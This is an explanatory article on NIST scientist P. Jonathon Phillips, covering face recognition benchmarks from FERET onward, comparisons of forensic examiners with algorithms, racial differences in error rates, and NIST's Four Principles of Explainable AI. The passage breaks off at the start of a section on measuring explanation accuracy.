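# P. Jonathon Phillips and NIST's Four Principles of Explainable AI

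## Who is P. Jonathon Phillips, and how did his tests measure face recognition?

P. Jonathon Phillips is an electronic engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Since 1993 he has studied how accurately computers recognize faces. Outside biometrics (the automatic identification of people by their faces, irises or fingerprints), he is known chiefly as the lead author of "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence", a NIST report on how AI systems of every kind should give reasons for their outputs. NIST released a draft in 2020 and the final version in 2021.

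According to the biography published with his *Survey of Automatic Face Recognition* (2007), Phillips earned a doctorate in operations research from Rutgers University, and his first job in face recognition was at the US Army Research Laboratory. There he did part of the work on the Face Recognition Technology program (FERET), which began in 1993. He moved to NIST in 1997. From 2000 to 2004 he was on assignment to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, where he managed the Human Identification at Distance program. NIST's *P. Jonathon Phillips (Fed)*, a staff page dated August 2024, still lists him in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. He did nearly all of his work with others, and someone else led the 2000 test.

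### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A face recognition algorithm takes two photographs and returns a similarity score, a number indicating how likely they are to show the same person. Verification uses this score to check a claimed identity. For example, when a traveler says who she is, the system compares her face with the photograph on file under that name. Identification compares a photograph of an unknown face, the probe, with a set of photographs of known people, the gallery, and ranks the gallery by score. Testers then count how often the right person comes first, or among the first ten.

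Verification also needs a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. Suppose an algorithm scores ten pairs of photographs on a scale of 0 to 100. Five pairs show the same person and score 92, 85, 78, 64 and 41. Five show different people and score 70, 48, 33, 21 and 10. With the threshold at 60, the system wrongly rejects one same-person pair (the 41) and wrongly accepts one different-person pair (the 70). Its false reject rate (FRR) and false accept rate (FAR) are both one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces the FAR to zero but doubles the FRR to 40%, because the system now also rejects the same-person pair that scored 64.

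An FRR is therefore meaningful only alongside the FAR. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a system that accepts everyone, which verifies 100% of legitimate users but also 100% of impostors. Evaluators usually fix the FAR, often at 0.1% (one impostor accepted in every 1,000), and compare the algorithms' FRRs at that level.

Another remedy is to measure accuracy without choosing a threshold. A plot of correct accepts against false accepts at every possible threshold forms a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a same-person pair scores higher than a different-person pair. The ten pairs above allow 25 such comparisons. The same-person pair scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect algorithm would give 1.0.

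### FERET

In the early 1990s, researchers reported impressive face-recognition results but had no way to compare them. Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms*, complained that most papers reported over 95% correct recognition on fewer than 50 people, and that few research groups used the same pictures. One earlier proposal for an evaluation method included experiments on five subjects.

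FERET, which the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored, supplied both the pictures and the test. Photographers worked in sessions of a day or two at George Mason University and Army Research Laboratory facilities. They took 5 to 11 images of each sitter, two from the front with different expressions and the rest at angles toward profile. Sometimes they asked sitters to put on glasses or pull their hair back, and some people returned months or years later for another set. By July 1996 the database held 1,564 sets, with 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Researchers received 503 sets to develop their algorithms on. The government withheld the rest so that nobody could tune an algorithm to them.

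The later tests grew out of the September 1996 test. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) described its procedure in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*.

1. Developers finished training their algorithms before the test began. An algorithm had to arrive with a general way of representing faces, since it could not adapt to the particular people in the gallery.
2. One of the testers went to the developers' site with 3,323 "target" images (the known faces) and 3,816 "query" images (the unknown ones). Every image carried its own random identity, so an algorithm could not exploit a label showing that two pictures were of one person.
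3. Within three days, the algorithm computed a similarity score for every query image against every target image, which comes to about 12.7 million scores.
4. The testers, who knew who was who, worked out the results from the scores.

Requiring all the scores was clever because it let the testers measure accuracy on "virtual galleries," each containing only some of the people in the full gallery, without running the algorithm again. They could score a virtual gallery of 100 people, then 200, and so on up to 1,000, to see how accuracy changed with size. They could also draw several galleries of the same size to see how much a result depended on who was in them.

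The sequestering was less strict than it sounds, since the test mixed held-back images with ones that researchers already had.

A test also had to be neither too easy nor too hard, which Phillips and his co-authors called the "three bears problem", after the Goldilocks story. If a test is too easy, developers only tune their existing algorithms, and if it is too hard, every algorithm fails and nobody learns which approach is promising. The researchers controlled difficulty through their choice of images, sorting the probes into four levels: a second photograph from the same sitting, a photograph from the same day with a different camera and lighting, a photograph from another day, and one from at least a year later.

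When the probe photograph came from the same sitting as the gallery photograph, the best algorithm that located faces automatically ranked the right person first 78% of the time in August 1994, with 317 people in the gallery. In March 1997 the best score was 95%, with 1,196 people. Scores were lower when the photographs came from different days. The University of Southern California's algorithm scored 57 to 58% in both 1995 and 1997, while the MIT Media Laboratory's rose from 39% in March 1995 to 51% in September 1996. Probes taken a year or more later were the hardest.

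The most useful result may be that an algorithm's performance depended on which people were in the gallery. When the testers split the people into separate galleries of about 200, average accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% on same-sitting probes and from 24% to 69% on different-day probes. One University of Maryland algorithm ranked from third to ninth depending on the gallery, so anyone free to choose the gallery could have made it look strong or weak. The best algorithm at identification was also not reliably the best at verification.

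Phillips and his colleagues said that the test measured only laboratory performance and did not account for speed or the other problems of a working system. A different objection is about the purpose of the photographs. Palumbo (2026), in *These were the ‘Adams and Eves’ of facial recognition technology*, described how the artist Trevor Paglen found a 1990s Defense Department dataset with the faces of thousands of government employees, and now exhibits a selection as "It Began as a Military Experiment". The sponsor and the decade fit FERET, although FERET had photographed only 1,199 people by 1996. Paglen marks each face with the points that an algorithm measures, and surveillance is a long-running theme in his work. The FERET sitters cooperated with the photographers, which is some evidence that they were willing, but it doesn't show whether they foresaw what the technology would become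 or how widely their pictures would circulate.

### The vendor tests of 2000 and 2002

By 2000, companies were selling face recognition, and government agencies kept asking whether it worked. Duane Blackburn, a young Navy engineer, had concluded that the products did not perform as advertised. The Service to America Medals, an award program for federal employees, credited him with starting, assembling and managing the team for the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000. NIST designed the test, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000* (2010) traces the design to FERET and to Phillips's writing on evaluation. Phillips was by then at DARPA, one of the test's three sponsors, and was the third author of its report.

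Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2000), in *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report*, kept the core of the FERET test. Five vendors compared each of 13,872 images with all the others, making more than 192 million comparisons. They also added a small trial of complete products, including cameras and lighting, with live people at a simulated access point. They warned that the report was not a "Buyer's Guide". They treated the image test as the first of three stages and said a buyer should follow it with a scenario evaluation, which tries a whole system in a mock-up of its intended use, and then an operational evaluation.

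Phillips told Route Fifty for its late 2002 article *Who is It?* that the best face recognition systems of 2000 were about 98% accurate on images captured minutes apart, but 65% accurate on images captured 18 months apart.

Phillips directed the next test, FRVT 2002, and wrote its report with Patrick Grother, Ross Micheals, Elham Tabassi, Blackburn and Mike Bone. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 mandated the test, and sixteen agencies sponsored it, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Australian Customs. Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base at Dahlgren, Virginia. This time the testers had withheld every image from the companies before the test. The larger of two sub-tests used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications, which let the team measure things it could not have measured with a thousand faces.

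The best systems verified 90% of legitimate users at a false accept rate of 1%, and 82% at a rate of 0.1%. In identification, the best system put the right person first 85% of the time in a gallery of 800 and 73% of the time in a gallery of 37,437. Phillips and his colleagues summarized this as a loss of two to three percentage points each time the gallery doubled. Accuracy also fell by about five points for each year between photographs, and it differed by sex and age.

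Sunlight greatly reduced accuracy. When matching an indoor photograph to an outdoor one taken the same day, the best system verified only 54% of people at a FAR of 1%, compared with 95% when both were taken indoors. While his team was still writing the report, Phillips had told Route Fifty that he thought the technology was mature enough for real-world use. These results supported his view for indoor settings such as visa counters, but not for use on the street.

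Street surveillance was nonetheless one of the planned uses. FRVT 2002 included a watch list task, in which a system has to determine whether a face belongs to someone on a list of wanted people. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and identified 77% of the people on a 25-person list and 69% of those on a 300-person list. The objections about surveillance and consent are both stronger here than for FERET. FERET's sitters had posed for a research program, whereas the 37,437 people in the visa archive had handed over their photographs to get a visa. The testers protected these people's privacy by encoding their names and printing stand-in pictures in the report, but that was no substitute for asking their consent.

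### The Grand Challenge and the test of 2006

Phillips next managed the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, from May 2004 to March 2006. It was a development project, meant to improve face recognition as well as measure it. In his slides for the *FRGC and ICE Workshop* (Phillips, 2006), he described the goal as cutting the error rate at a FAR of 0.1% from 20%, roughly the state of the art in FRVT 2002, to 2%.

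Researchers received large sets of new images from the University of Notre Dame, including high-resolution stills and three-dimensional scans. By March 2006, their self-reported verification rates were 99% on the stills and 98% on the scans, which met or exceeded the goal. Phillips labeled these "qualified results" because the researchers had the data. He reserved the term "gold standard" for independent tests.

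That independent test was FRVT 2006, which Phillips again directed. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists 22 organizations from 10 countries that submitted algorithms. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues wrote in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* that the main change in protocol was that developers no longer ran the test on their own machines. They sent finished programs to NIST, which ran them on a server with no internet connection. No person from the Grand Challenge images appeared in the test. For the first time, the evaluation also had human volunteers do the same task as the machines.

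Whether the algorithms met the goal depended on the pictures. On Notre Dame's studio-quality stills, four algorithms had a false reject rate of 2% or less at a false accept rate of 0.1%, and the best had a median false reject rate of 0.8%. On a similar collection from Sandia National Laboratories, the best algorithm just missed the goal. On the small, heavily compressed visa photographs from 2002, the best median was 2.6%. When one of the two pictures was taken in uncontrolled lighting, the best median was 11%.

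### Did the error rate halve every two years?

According to NIST's staff page, the competitions documented a "Moore's law" of face recognition, in which the error rate fell by half every two years from 1993 to 2023. Phillips's 2007 survey gives a false rejection rate of 79% in 1993 and 1% in 2006, both at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Halving every two years would have reduced 79% to about 0.9% over those 13 years, which is close to the reported 1%.

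It fits the endpoints, anyway. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues gave two milestones in between, and these sit well off the line.

| Year | Test images | Reported FRR at FAR 0.1% | FRR if halved every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET, different days | 79% | 79% |
| 1997 | FERET, different days | about 53% (a fall of a third) | 20% |
| 2002 | Visa photographs | 20% | 3.5% |
| 2006 | Notre Dame stills | 1% | 0.9% |
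| 2006 | Visa photographs | 2.6% | 0.9% |

The error rate fell more slowly than the rule of halving every two years for nine years, then much faster for four. But the pictures also changed between 2002 and 2006, and Phillips and his colleagues attributed the twentyfold improvement to better algorithms, higher resolution and more consistent lighting together. On the visa photographs, the one dataset common to both tests, the improvement was 7.7-fold, which still beats the fourfold improvement that the rule would give. Over the full 13 years, though, ending on the visa photographs instead of the Notre Dame ones lengthens the halving time to a little over two and a half years.

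To gauge how much easier the new pictures were, the team behind the same paper ran one old baseline algorithm on every dataset. Its FRR was 87% on FERET's different-day images, 80% on the visa photographs and 39% on the Notre Dame stills. An algorithm that had not improved at all would therefore have seemed to halve its error when tested on the Notre Dame stills instead of the earlier sets. The baseline's similar scores on FERET and the visa photographs support treating the fall in error from 1997 to 2002 as largely real. A separate caveat is that the 1993 figure comes from a later re-creation of a 1990s method, with the eye positions supplied by hand.

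The extension to 2023 is harder to accept as a measurement. Fifteen halvings from 79% would put the FRR near 0.0024%, or one missed match in about 40,000. In his workshop slides, Phillips wanted 50,000 same-person comparisons to measure an error rate of 2%, because they would yield about 1,000 errors. At 0.0024%, the same comparisons would yield about one. In *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, Phillips, Grother and Micheals made a more careful version of the claim, that error fell a thousandfold over twenty years for frontal photographs in studio-like conditions.

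### NIST's tests today

NIST still tests face recognition, but under new names. It has split the old vendor test in two, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. One of the two, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, covers accuracy in verification and identification. The staff page includes the ongoing tests in the series it associates with Phillips, but other people write at least some of the reports. Kayee Hanaoka, Mei Lee Ngan, Patrick Grother and Austin Hom wrote *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (2022), on telling twins apart. Of the four, only Grother also co-wrote the 2002 report.

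The tests are now much larger. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor advertising its own results, reported first place in that year's mugshot searches, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million identities. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. NEC's algorithm missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August, Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reported narrowing gaps between vendors. By September the leaders in verification had shifted, while differences in accuracy between demographic groups persisted, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). In October NIST began to require newcomers to reach a minimum accuracy in verification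 before entering the identification test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

Blackburn, Bone and Phillips wanted two further rounds of testing between a NIST ranking and a working system. Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*, from March 2026, noted that NIST has no regulatory power over the technology but that its benchmarks often shape what governments and companies buy. Vendors that rank first have a strong incentive to advertise it. A buyer who relies only on the ranking knows how the algorithm performed on NIST's photographs but very little about how it will perform with the buyer's own cameras.

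## How do people and algorithms compare at matching faces, and how does race affect them?

An algorithm's error rate is of little use to a border agency that doesn't know how often its own officers make the same mistake. Phillips set out to measure both, working mainly with Alice O'Toole of the University of Texas at Dallas, who studies how people perceive faces. By 2007 they had evidence that the best algorithms could beat people at matching faces across a change of lighting. O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007) built on that result in *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*. They pointed out that ranking people against algorithms doesn't show whether the two do the task in comparable ways, or whether combining them would help. They found that the combination was more accurate than either alone.

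For the human part of FRVT 2006, Phillips and colleagues picked 80 pairs of frontal photographs from about 10 million in the Sandia collection. Only one photograph in each pair had controlled lighting. To get pairs of medium difficulty, they chose ones that three to five of eight algorithms had got wrong. Twenty-six undergraduates looked at each pair for two seconds and rated it from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people"). An algorithm from Tsinghua University beat the students, and two others did about as well as the students.

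The students' ratings could not be used to compare them with algorithms at a FAR below 5%, whereas the vendor tests usually compared algorithms at 0.1%. The students didn't know any of the people pictured, just as a guard at a checkpoint wouldn't. But they were undergraduates, so their results may not apply to the people who give opinions on photographs in court.

### Examiners, superrecognizers and algorithms in 2018

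Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested five groups of people. They recruited 57 forensic facial examiners from five continents, whose written conclusions can support a prosecution, and 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads. The 13 superrecognizers had no formal training, but had either qualified on a standard test or worked as superrecognizers, for example for London's Metropolitan Police. The two control groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who had forensic training but not in faces, and 31 students, who represented the general public.

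Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. They answered on a seven-point scale modeled on the wording examiners use in casework, from +3 (the observations strongly support that it is the same person) to −3 (they strongly support that it is not). The students took the test in one session. Everyone else had three months, and the examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their own tools. The test had only 20 pairs because that was how many examiners had said they were willing to do in three months.

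The four algorithms were deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs to turn a face into a list of numbers. The similarity score measures how close two of these lists are. None of the training photographs came from the collection used in the test.

| Participants | Number | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm, 2017 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
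| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Second algorithm, 2017 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Algorithm, 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm, 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |

The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, so each AUC is based on 96 comparisons, with a tie counting as half a correct one. The median examiner's AUC of 0.93 equals about 89 correct comparisons. The best algorithm got 92, about three more than the median examiner, but 35% of the examiners beat it.

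Scores varied widely within each group. At least one examiner, one reviewer and one superrecognizer scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant. So an examiner's job title is useful evidence of skill, but a court would learn more from that examiner's own test results.

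The errors that matter most in court are the confident ones. Examiners gave +3 to pairs of different people 0.9% of the time (about 4 of 456 judgments) and −3 to pairs of the same person 1.8% of the time (about 12 of 684). These low rates may partly reflect caution, since the forensic professionals used the ends of the scale less than the students and superrecognizers did. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) also found that examiners used all seven points and agreed with one another more, while superrecognizers' answers clustered at the confident ends.

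### What averaging adds

Phillips and his co-authors also tried the simplest form of fusion. They rescaled the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair of photographs. Here is an invented example with three pairs.

| Pair | Examiner | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same person) | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| B (same person) | +1 | +3 | +2 |
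| C (different people) | +2 | +0.5 | +1.25 |

The examiner wrongly rates C above B, and the algorithm wrongly rates C above A, so each has an AUC of 0.5. Averaging their ratings puts both A and B above C, for an AUC of 1.0. Averaging works here because the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes. It would not have helped if both had rated C above the same pair.

In the real data, combining one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1.0. This was better than combining two examiners' judgments, which Phillips and colleagues took as a sign that people and machines have different strengths. Combining an examiner with the 2015 algorithm brought no improvement. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners or three superrecognizers to reach a median of 1.0. Ten students combined reached only 0.88, less than a single typical examiner.

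A perfect AUC means that some threshold would have separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs, but an examiner with a single case has to choose the threshold beforehand. In the example, the fused AUC is perfect even though the different-person pair averages +1.25, which leans toward a match. The study also had only eight different-person pairs, too few to measure a FAR anywhere near 0.1%.

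The choice of pairs also affected the scores. The researchers began with 9,307 photographs of 507 people at the University of Notre Dame and screened them for difficulty, using the mistakes of algorithms from 2006, of students, and of examiners who had seen the images for 30 seconds. They didn't screen with the newer neural networks, which may have tilted the comparison toward the networks, since the test was full of pairs already known to fool people. The 2015 algorithm scored 0.68 here but 0.947 on another test that Phillips and O'Toole have used, with 84 pairs. An algorithm that was as accurate as an examiner on these 20 pairs might therefore not be on a different set.

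The study used only roughly frontal faces and did not compare accuracy across demographic groups. Phillips and his co-authors said work remained to be done on other poses, demographic comparisons, low-quality images and video. They also disclosed that the University of Maryland was seeking a patent on parts of the two 2017 algorithms, with three of the co-authors as inventors.

### Examiners and teams under harder conditions

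Later studies have made the examiners' advantage look narrower. *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* (2024) reports that examiners beat untrained people on faces of their own race but not on faces of another race. They were better at spotting someone disguised as another person, but not consistently better when people had disguised themselves to avoid recognition. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, superrecognizers were more accurate on the 84-pair test than examiners had been in an earlier study, especially when they saw the faces for only two seconds. Examiners compare faces slowly, feature by feature, and their skill appears only when they have time to do this.

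The most important qualification of the 2018 study comes from *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), which examined when fusion reduces accuracy. The researchers fused the responses of each of 73 people, from students to examiners, with those of the 2015 algorithm on the 84-pair test. The closer the person's accuracy was to the machine's, the more the human-machine pair gained over its better member. People up to 0.092 AUC less accurate than the machine could still improve on its results, but fusion with people below that level usually reduced accuracy. In total, 18 of the 73 human-machine pairs did worse than the machine alone.

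They then went back to the 20 pairs from 2018. Fusing the judgments of all 184 participants with those of the best algorithm gave a mean AUC of 0.944, slightly below the algorithm's own 0.958. Fusing only the judgments of people whose accuracy was close enough to the algorithm's, and otherwise accepting the algorithm's answer, raised the mean to 0.975. So the advice to combine people with machines holds for skilled people, and an agency has to test its staff to find out who they are. The cut-off is also hard to apply to other tests, since it was 0.188 here, about twice as large as on the other test. The researchers chose each cut-off on the same data they used to measure its benefit, which makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it would be with new people and faces.

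Averaging also differs from what most agencies mean by human oversight, because in the fusion experiments no person or algorithm could overrule another. Phillips and his co-authors cite other experiments in which people saw the machine's answer and made the final decision themselves. These people sometimes overrode correct answers, even when they knew that the machine was generally more accurate than they were.

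### An other-race effect in algorithms

People recognize faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, and psychologists mostly attribute this to experience from infancy onward. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in the algorithms submitted to FRVT 2006. Eight came from France, Germany and the United States, and five from China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers put each algorithm's scores on a common scale and added them within each region to get one combined score (a "fusion") for the Western algorithms and one for the East Asian algorithms.

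The researchers first compared the Western and East Asian fusions on every available pair of young adults, about 3.4 million Caucasian pairs and 205,000 East Asian pairs (the paper's terms). At the low false accept rates that security systems need, the Western fusion was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian fusion on East Asian faces.

But the two people in a pair could also differ in sex or age, so a second experiment used 40 pairs of each race, matched on both. It measured accuracy over all thresholds and included 26 students, 16 Caucasian and 10 East Asian. This time both fusions did better on Caucasian faces, and the gap was much larger for the Western fusion. The students showed the usual other-race effect, but race affected their accuracy less than the algorithms'.

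The East Asian fusion did better on Caucasian faces in one experiment and on East Asian faces in the other, but in both, the gap between the races depended on where the developers worked. The obvious explanation is training data, since an algorithm, like a person, gets good at the faces it has seen most. Phillips and his co-authors thought this plausible but called their hypotheses tentative, because developers had submitted finished programs and NIST could not see the photographs used to train them. The researchers did know that all the developers had taken part in the earlier Grand Challenge, whose images were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. If every team trained on those images and the East Asian teams added their own photographs, the results would look much as they did. They would also look that way if the Caucasian faces in this collection happened to be easier to tell apart.

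Experiments in which researchers controlled the training provide better evidence for the training explanation. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes an early neural network that did better on whichever race, Asian or Caucasian, made up most of its training data. In a 2012 study, balanced training reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. Cavazos and her colleagues knew of no such experiment on modern deep networks, which need huge and messy collections of photographs.

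### One threshold, unequal errors

Their own experiment showed that the size of the racial gap depends on how accuracy is measured. They ran four algorithms, including the best one from the 2018 study, on indoor photographs from Notre Dame of Caucasian and East Asian people. The two newest algorithms had almost no racial gap in AUC, scoring above 0.999 for both groups, and one scored slightly higher on East Asian faces. But at very low FARs, all four were more accurate on Caucasian faces. AUC averages over every threshold, most of which no border agency would use, so it can hide a difference at the few it would use. The gap also tended to grow as the pairs got harder.

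At any fixed threshold, all four algorithms had a higher FAR for East Asian faces than for Caucasian ones. An agency that uses one threshold for everyone therefore accepts a larger share of East Asian impostors. It could equalize the FARs by setting a higher threshold for East Asian faces, but the system would then wrongly reject more legitimate East Asian travelers and would have to assign everyone a race first. Cavazos and her co-authors recommended a separate threshold for each group, though they noted that race does not divide into distinct biological categories. Studies they reviewed had found the same threshold problem with African American faces, even in two algorithms that were more accurate on those faces overall.

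*Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) also showed that accuracy estimates change when the test's pairs of photos of different people must share a race or sex. A test full of easy pairs, such as a young white man and an elderly Asian woman, makes an algorithm look better than it would against an impostor who resembles the victim.

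Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), rather than Phillips, wrote NIST's large study of demographic differences in face recognition. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Its main result was that, in many but not all algorithms, demographic groups differed much more in false positives (wrongly matching two people) than in false negatives (failing to match one person's photographs). *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), which reproduces NIST's summary, reports that false positives were more frequent for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer doesn't have to give up accuracy for fairness but does have to check the particular algorithm.

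Removing the algorithm wouldn't eliminate racial bias, and Cavazos (2020) listed the belief that it would as a myth in slides for a NIST conference. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) describes a test of Black and White faces on which untrained people of both races did poorly and two leading algorithms made no errors. This is strong evidence that the best algorithms are now more accurate than ordinary people on both groups of faces. The test can't show whether the algorithms are equally accurate on both groups, because they made no errors to compare, and the gaps in the 2019 experiment appeared at very low FARs.

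NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page has a running table, dated March 2025, of how each algorithm's two error rates vary by age, sex and race. Police photographs are often worse than the ones in these tests, so Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, degraded computer-generated faces with blur, poor lighting, low resolution and changes of pose. Even for the worst-affected groups, accuracy stayed well above that of many traditional forensic methods. They warned that this accuracy alone does not justify using the technology, because much depends on what police do with the result.

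At least nine wrongful arrests tied to face recognition errors had been documented in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A search of a large gallery returns the faces most similar to the probe, so the reviewing officer has to tell apart the people the algorithm found hardest to distinguish. The officer is in a much worse position than the examiners in 2018, who rated each pair without seeing the algorithm's score.

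## What do the four principles require, and how can each be measured?

An officer who searches a gallery gets back a list of similar faces, but nothing to show what makes them similar. A bank clerk may likewise not know why software refused a loan. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) addresses what explanations such systems should provide, and to whom. Phillips wrote it with Carina Hahn and Amy Yates, who also worked on the face comparisons, and with Peter Fontana, Kristen Greene, David Broniatowski and Mark Przybocki.

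The first principle requires only that an explanation exist, even if it is false or unintelligible. The other three principles set the standards. To illustrate the difference, suppose a lender's system refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income. It refuses an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,350, or 45%, toward her debts.

| Principle | Requirement | Passes | Fails |
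|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | "Refused because of your debts." | "Refused." |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | "Your debt payments take 45% of your income. The limit is 40%." | "Variable 17 exceeded its bound by 0.05." |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why or how the system produced its output | The same 45% explanation | "You have not lived at your address long enough." |
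| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions its designers planned for, and when sufficiently confident | "Your income is missing, so the system cannot assess this application." | A refusal because the system read a blank income box as zero |

The message about variable 17 is true, and an engineer at the bank might understand it. Everyone can understand the message about the address, but it is false. When NIST released the draft in August 2020, Phillips used *Star Trek* to illustrate the role of the audience. In his example, a doctor may need only Spock's technical reasons for a treatment, while the patient may want Kirk to explain how it relates to their life.

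Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but "your debt payments take 45% of your income" is still an accurate explanation of it. The system could also be right to refuse her but give a false reason. False reasons can also cause mistakes in later decisions. In an example from Phillips and his co-authors, an algorithm points a face examiner to the useful parts of a face, and an inaccurate explanation could lead the examiner to the wrong conclusion.

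Phillips and his co-authors illustrated knowledge limits with a system that classifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird, which is within its domain, but is too blurred to identify, it should report that its confidence is too low. The second case needs a confidence threshold, which involves the same kind of trade-off as a threshold in face recognition. This principle differs a little from the others because it mainly governs whether the system should answer at all, although Phillips and his co-authors presented it as a property of explanations.

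### How much detail is enough?

The second and third principles can conflict. A full account of how a system works may be accurate but useless to most people, while a short one leaves out most of the process. Phillips and colleagues illustrated this with a National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The first two words are the whole explanation. By some measures it isn't very accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. But Phillips and colleagues judged the brevity appropriate because many people have to understand the alert and act quickly.

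What suits a situation depends on the explanation's purpose, meaning why someone wants it, and that in turn shapes its style. They described style by three elements:

- **Detail** runs from sparse, such as an alert that a computer has slowed down because of overheating, to an extensive technical report.
- **Interaction** has three levels. A declarative explanation is fixed, one-way interaction lets a person choose the query, and two-way interaction works like a conversation, with the machine also asking questions.
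- **Format** can be a graph, text, speech, or even a siren whose pitch indicates what is wrong.

An engineer debugging the lender's system would want a long account of its internal steps, and the applicant would want two sentences.

This flexibility is sensible, but it makes "accuracy" cover both truth and completeness. A measure that gave the incomplete tornado warning the same low score as the false message about the applicant's address would be of little use to a regulator, who should tolerate only the warning.

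### From draft to final version

The first principle was stricter in the draft. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, says it called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. The final wording is "outputs and/or processes", and Phillips and colleagues added that not all AI systems may require explanations. They defined a process broadly, to include a system's design, its documentation and information about the data behind it.

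Some loosening was reasonable, since not every film recommendation needs a written justification. But read literally, the final version would let the lender satisfy the first principle by publishing a description of its system, without telling the refused applicant why she was refused.

The draft also had five kinds of explanation. The final text replaces them with purpose and style, although its abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation".

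### Measuring whether people understand

"I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability," Phillips told NIST in 2020. The final version of "Four Principles of Explainable AI" didn't settle which benchmarks to use. Explanations had no equivalent of FERET, so Phillips and his colleagues could only review tests that other researchers had tried.

The most direct test of meaningfulness is whether people can predict what the system will do. In forward simulation, the tester shows people an input and asks them to predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the tester shows them an input and its output, then asks what the output would be if the input changed in a particular way. If volunteers correctly predict 12 of the lender's next 20 decisions without explanations and 17 with them, they have learned something from the explanations about how the system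 behaves.

More information doesn't always help. In experiments on house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a less transparent model's outputs better than a more transparent one's, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them. Other researchers measure whether explanations help people do a task. Lai and Tan, for example, compared how well people spotted fake hotel reviews with and without a machine's explanations. Still others ask people to rate their satisfaction with an explanation. This is easier but gives weaker evidence, since the false message about the address could fully satisfy an applicant.

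An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well without being true. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, described a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but doesn't use race. Because those two factors are correlated with race in the data, the explanation "because they are black" could predict the model's outputs fairly well, but it would be false about how the model works.

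### Measuring whether explanations are true

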